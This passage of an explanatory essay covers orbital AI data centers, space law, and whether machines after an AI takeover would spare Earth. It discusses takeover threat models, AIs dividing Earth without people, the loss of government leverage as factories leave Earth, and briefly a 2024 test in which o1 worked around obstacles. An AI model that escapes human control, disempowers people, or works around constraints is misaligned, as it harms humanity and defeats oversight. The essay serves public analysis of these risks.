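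|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 49.9% | 49% | 33% |
| One month | 49% | 33% | 0.02% |
| One week | 45% | 5% | practically nothing |

If output doubled once a year, the fastest rate Binder calculated, an AI could spare Earth for a month and fall only slightly behind. If output doubled every week, which Davidson and MacAskill consider for the last phase of an industrial explosion, the AI would lose nearly everything by sparing Earth for that long. Even an AI that cared about people far more than a billionth might not accept that loss, especially if it expected the winner to kill everyone anyway.

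One caring AI among many would not be enough to protect Earth. Greenblatt points out that if even some AIs wanted to expand quickly, they would, unless the others stopped them or all of them reached an agreement. Each AI would give up little by accepting a shared limit on the use of Earth, since none would fall behind the others. But AIs able to make such an agreement could also agree to divide Earth among themselves without including people.

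Christiano thinks rivalry among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Soares thinks one AI would win too quickly for the rivalry to matter much, in which case Earth's fate would depend on the winner's values. If Christiano is right, even AIs with fairly good values could destroy Earth, because any that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

### An economy that people own

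Machines might instead stay under the control of companies, governments or other human owners. These owners live on Earth and want clean air and food, so they have a reason to protect it even without any special concern for other people. Only this case applies to the orbital data centers that companies are planning now.

But human owners are also far less patient than the AIs in Christiano's argument. A company that values next year's profits 5 percent less than this year's loses about 0.4 percent of a project's value with each month of delay. That is more than 200 million times the share of the universe lost to a month's delay in Ord's calculation. Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and an ordinary company would lose several thousand times that much.

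Sparing Earth also requires the largest sacrifice at the beginning. While nearly all machines are on Earth, leaving would mean giving up nearly the whole economy. Once space industry has grown to the same size as Earth's, leaving would still mean giving up half. Earth's share falls to a billionth only after space industry has doubled about 30 more times. A company that reports to shareholders every quarter cannot ignore these early losses, even if an owner planning a million years ahead could.

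Governments have set aside about 17 percent of the world's land as protected areas. Sparing Earth would mean setting aside only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the Sun's planets. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay used a similar comparison to argue that machines might treat Earth as a park. Another reader objected that countries mostly protect land with little economic value, whereas Earth would be valuable in the early decades of a machine economy.

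Climate change shows how people who care about Earth can still damage it. Each company or country gets most of the benefit from its own emissions and suffers only a small part of the harm. The owners of a fast-growing machine economy would face the same incentive with waste heat, land and launches. They would need rules that bind their competitors too, because an owner who held back alone would lose business without preventing much of the damage.

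### What today's models can show

Tests of current AI models can provide some evidence on these questions. They can show whether models trained on human writing help people at some loss to themselves, and whether models work around obstacles as o1 did in the 2024 test. If models regularly harmed people for tiny gains, Christiano's argument would look much weaker. If they accepted small losses to avoid harming people, even when they believed nobody was watching, that would give it some support.

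But a model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A slight preference for saving Earth may also disappear in long projects. One reader of Greenblatt's essay pointed out that a model might choose to save Earth if that took a single step, but drop the idea during a plan with thousands of steps, since it could put another goal first at any of them.

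The biggest difficulty is that no model has ever controlled the Sun's energy output. Yudkowsky compares this with a friend who seems to have no ambition but has never been offered control of the world. The friend's quiet life is little evidence of what he would do with the offer. Evidence of kindness has the same problem, because a model that is considerate today depends on people for its electricity, chips and continued operation, while an AI economy with its own factories in space would not. That economy might also run on models that earlier AIs had designed, and researchers can't yet test whether a slight concern for people would survive those redesigns.

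## Who would have authority over machines in space

Keeping machines and people apart would take rules that bind every owner. The main rules for space date from 1967, when governments owned almost every satellite.

### A treaty between governments

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space. It sets duties for governments, which have to pass them on to companies. Three articles matter most for a satellite that computes:

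- Under Article II, no country can claim any part of space as its territory, whether by occupying it or by any other means. An orbit full of American data centers would not become American.
- Under Article VI, each country is responsible for what its companies do in space and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision." The United States therefore answers to other countries for SpaceX's satellites.
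- Under Article VIII, the country that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Going to space doesn't change who owns it.

The launching country is also liable for damage to other countries. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) point out in *In orbit* that these rules cover physical damage but not the losses a data center is most likely to cause, such as outages and stolen data. The rules would also be hard to apply to ozone loss, since nobody could easily trace it to one country's satellites.

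Supervision is the weakest part of the law on computing in space. The United States licenses launches, radio use and Earth imaging, but has no specific rules for AI data centers in orbit, according to Project DisCo, a technology policy blog. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon to other countries but doesn't cover satellites, so foreign inspectors have no right to visit them. A government that wanted to check what a satellite computes would have to inspect it before launch or trust the operator's records.

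### Whose law applies on board

Lupi and de Sá e Frade write that other laws can apply in addition to the registering country's. If an American satellite processed a French patient's records, European privacy law might treat that as sending the data abroad, which requires safeguards that are hard to apply to automatic processing in orbit. National Law Review describes a scenario in which China and Russia also apply their laws whenever the satellite passes overhead. Their claim to authority would be weak, because a country's territory doesn't extend into orbit.

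Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes borrowing a rule from shipping, so that the registering country's law would cover a satellite's data as well as its hardware. Owners might then look for countries with low taxes and light rules, which are part of the reason Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register nearly half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Satellite owners have less choice than shipowners because only a country involved in the launch can register a satellite. But arranging a launch counts as involvement, so a small country could still sell registrations.

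Other governments can instead exert control through access to their markets. Under Article 27 of the draft EU Space Act, as Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe it, some providers could supply space-based data in Europe only if it came from satellites on the EU's register. The draft may change, and such a rule would influence only owners who want European customers.

### Minerals, sunlight and taxes

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can own what it mines in space, since Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory but doesn't mention minerals. The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws that let companies keep what they extract. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have led to an international system for sharing the benefits, but fewer than 20 countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China did not. In practice, the first companies to mine in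 space will probably keep what they extract.

Article VIII might not cover a satellite made on the Moon from lunar soil. It gives a country jurisdiction over a registered object "launched into outer space", and this satellite would already be in space when it was built. The builder's home country would still be responsible for it under Article VI, but a machine with no human owner might have no home country.

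The Outer Space Treaty doesn't limit how much sunlight anyone can collect. Power Magazine notes that no binding rule caps the number of satellites in an orbital shell either, so a company can shut others out of a shell by filling it, without claiming any territory. Article IX of the treaty requires "due regard" for other countries' interests and forbids harming Earth's environment by bringing in "extraterrestrial matter." A swarm of collectors that dimmed the Sun wouldn't bring in any such matter, so countries that lost sunlight would have to rely on the vaguer "due regard" requirement. Any country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice.

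Governments can at least tax the machines' owners. As TaxProf Blog explains, countries can tax their residents on all their income, but nonresidents only on income that arises within the country. The United States can therefore tax an American company's orbital profits, while a country whose people only use the satellites may collect little. Even the American rules are incomplete. According to BDO's *Five Critical Tax Questions for the Emerging Orbital Economy*, it is unsettled whether an orbital data center counts as US property, and the answer could change one facility's first-year deductions by tens of millions of dollars.

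### Zoning Earth for people

Jeff Bezos has urged a stricter separation for a decade. In 2016 he told a conference that heavy industry should move to space and that Earth should be "rezoned" for homes and light industry (Fortune, 2016). He made the same case in 2019 (Axios, *Bezos dreams of our space future*, 2019). In Paris in June 2026, he said that moving polluting industry off Earth could make the whole planet like Paris's parks and let it support three times as many people (Associated Press recording, *LIVE*, 2026).

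None of these statements explains who would enforce the zones or whether data centers count as light industry. Bezos told CNBC in May 2026 that in the near term, companies would need as much computing on the ground as they could arrange.

A city can enforce zoning because it can refuse building permits and send inspectors. Nobody has that power over the whole planet, so nearly 200 governments would each have to enforce a legal limit on ground computing at home. Violations would be easy to spot, since a gigawatt data center and its power lines are visible from orbit. The harder problem is that a government could offer to host violators for a share of their savings, which were $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt in the earlier example.

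Countries have kept similar agreements before. Members of the Antarctic Treaty agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, and the ban has held, but nobody was making money from mining there. The Montreal Protocol is a better comparison because it phased out profitable chemicals that destroy ozone. It worked partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and partly because industry found affordable substitutes. A zoning treaty would therefore be much more realistic once computing in orbit cost about the same as computing on the ground.

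A ban in one country would have less effect. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers in the United States until the country has strong safeguards, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. Developers could then build in other countries, which for now is far easier than building in orbit.

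Full separation would also make people dependent on whoever ran the machines. If Earth kept only light computing, its hospitals, banks and governments would have to buy the rest from orbit. An article in The Space Review reports that during the conflict between the United States and Iran, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the US government. Countries that rented computing from American or Chinese satellites would run the same risk of being cut off, and the article argues that they should have a say before companies fill the best orbits.

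### From town councils to launch licenses

Communities have power over data centers on the ground. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* quotes one industry tracker's estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. A town can bargain over noise, water and taxes before it grants a permit. Afterward, a regulator can change the electricity price, and a court can order the operator to stop.

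A company that puts computers in orbit deals mainly with two federal agencies, the FCC for radio frequencies and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for launches. One approval can cover a whole constellation of satellites. President Trump has ordered agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews for launches, so the federal government is also giving up some of its control.

In July 2026, a petition asked the FCC to pause orbital data center applications and study their combined environmental effects. The FCC had proposed in 2025 to exempt space operations from such reviews, on the grounds that the operations and their effects occur outside the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026). It approved SpaceX's constellation in November despite the petition. Satellites have no equivalent of the county hearing where a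 resident could challenge a data center.

National governments keep strong control over satellites as long as the satellites come from Earth. Consider a fleet of evenly mixed ages, in which satellites last five years and 9 percent of the chips fail each year. If a government stopped all launches to it, the fleet would lose half its computing in a little over two years. That is slower than cutting off a building's electricity, but few companies could ignore it. Without launching anything, governments can also act through the courts, which can order the owner's staff to switch satellites off.

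Force is a poor substitute for legal authority over satellites. Nobody can board a satellite the way police enter a building. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million, and debris from the attack would threaten the attacker's own satellites.

This power would be concentrated in very few hands. Tokos (2026) notes in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* that even Starlink's main rivals rely on SpaceX's rockets, and relays a comparison with the chartered trading companies of the 17th century. The best known, Britain's East India Company, came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament could restrain the company because it depended on Britain for its charter, loans and troops, but Parliament didn't end the company's rule until 1858.

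### When the factories leave too

The table shows how each source of control changes as more of the supply chain leaves Earth.

| Source of control | Data center on the ground | Satellites made on Earth | Satellites made in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | Every site | Factories and launch sites | Little or none |
| Electricity | Grid or fuel supply | None | None |
| Launches | None | Every replacement | Imported parts only |
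| Radio licenses and ground stations | Few | Needed to serve Earth | Needed only to serve Earth |
| Chips and spare parts | Regular deliveries | A new satellite about every five years | Shrinks as local production grows |
| Courts | Reach the owner and the building | Reach the owner | Reach an owner who is on Earth |

Maintaining a fleet of a million satellites from Earth would take about 2,400 Starship flights a year, even if the satellites were light. If lunar factories made 99 percent of the mass, delivering the rest would take about 96 flights a year, allowing for the extra mass needed to land cargo on the Moon. At 99.99 percent, one flight a year would be enough, and ten flights could deliver a decade's supply.

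Chips would probably be the last parts that factories in space still had to import from Earth, so a government that controlled the chip supply could still slow the whole industry. But an owner could prepare for an embargo by stockpiling chips. Once the factories could make everything themselves, a launch ban would not affect them.

Dependence on customers on Earth would be the last source of leverage governments had over machines in space. An orbital company that earns its money from people on Earth needs radio licenses, ground stations and permission to sell, but machines that mostly traded with one another would not.

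### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this kind of dependence protects people more than most of them realize. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People can influence institutions even when they don't vote or protest, because the institutions fail without them.

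If AI replaces human labor, that protection weakens even if no machine rebels. Competition pushes companies to hand over decisions to AI, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies can then use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say over most of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, partly because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

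Moving computation off Earth could reduce competition for land and energy, making absolute disempowerment less likely. But it would also remove the permits, power lines and deliveries that still give people some control over machines, making relative disempowerment more likely. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts even the comfortable future it describes as a real loss.

The argument has weak points. Democracies support many people whose labor they don't need, including pensioners, partly because those people vote. Norway stayed democratic after oil made its government rich, though its institutions were already strong. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that no known society has run without human work, so history can't settle the question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If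 lunar factories could never make their own chips, for example, people would keep much of their control over machines in space.

### Owning a share

People could also benefit as owners. Bezos told CNBC that the economy isn't fixed in size and that everyone should share in its growth. Kulveit and colleagues accept that after wages fall, people might still gain through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income.

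People could become much richer from a space economy without controlling its machines. World output is around $115 trillion a year, or about $14,000 per person. If a space economy grew to 100 times that size, 1 percent of it, shared equally, would give each person another $14,000 a year.

But ownership is far from equal now. SpaceX's stock offering in June 2026 raised $85 billion (LaRivee and Petit, 2026, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*), about 5 percent of the company's value at the offering price. Tokos lists venture capital firms, executives and Google among the biggest winners. Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, countries are supposed to use space for the benefit of all countries, but the treaty has no way to collect or pay out money. *Adapting Land Value Taxation to Space* suggests taxing owners for the places they occupy in space, as some economists would tax land,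 and sharing part of the proceeds.

Alaska already does something similar with its oil revenue, investing part of it in a fund and paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the payment to about half what the usual formula would have given. Alaska's supreme court later upheld the cut, though residents could still vote the governor out.

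Shareholders in a space company need someone to enforce their claims. A court can make the company pay while it needs launches, chips and customers from Earth. If it stopped needing them, shareholders would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. People who want a lasting share would therefore do better to secure both the income and a way to enforce their right to it while the company still depends on Earth.
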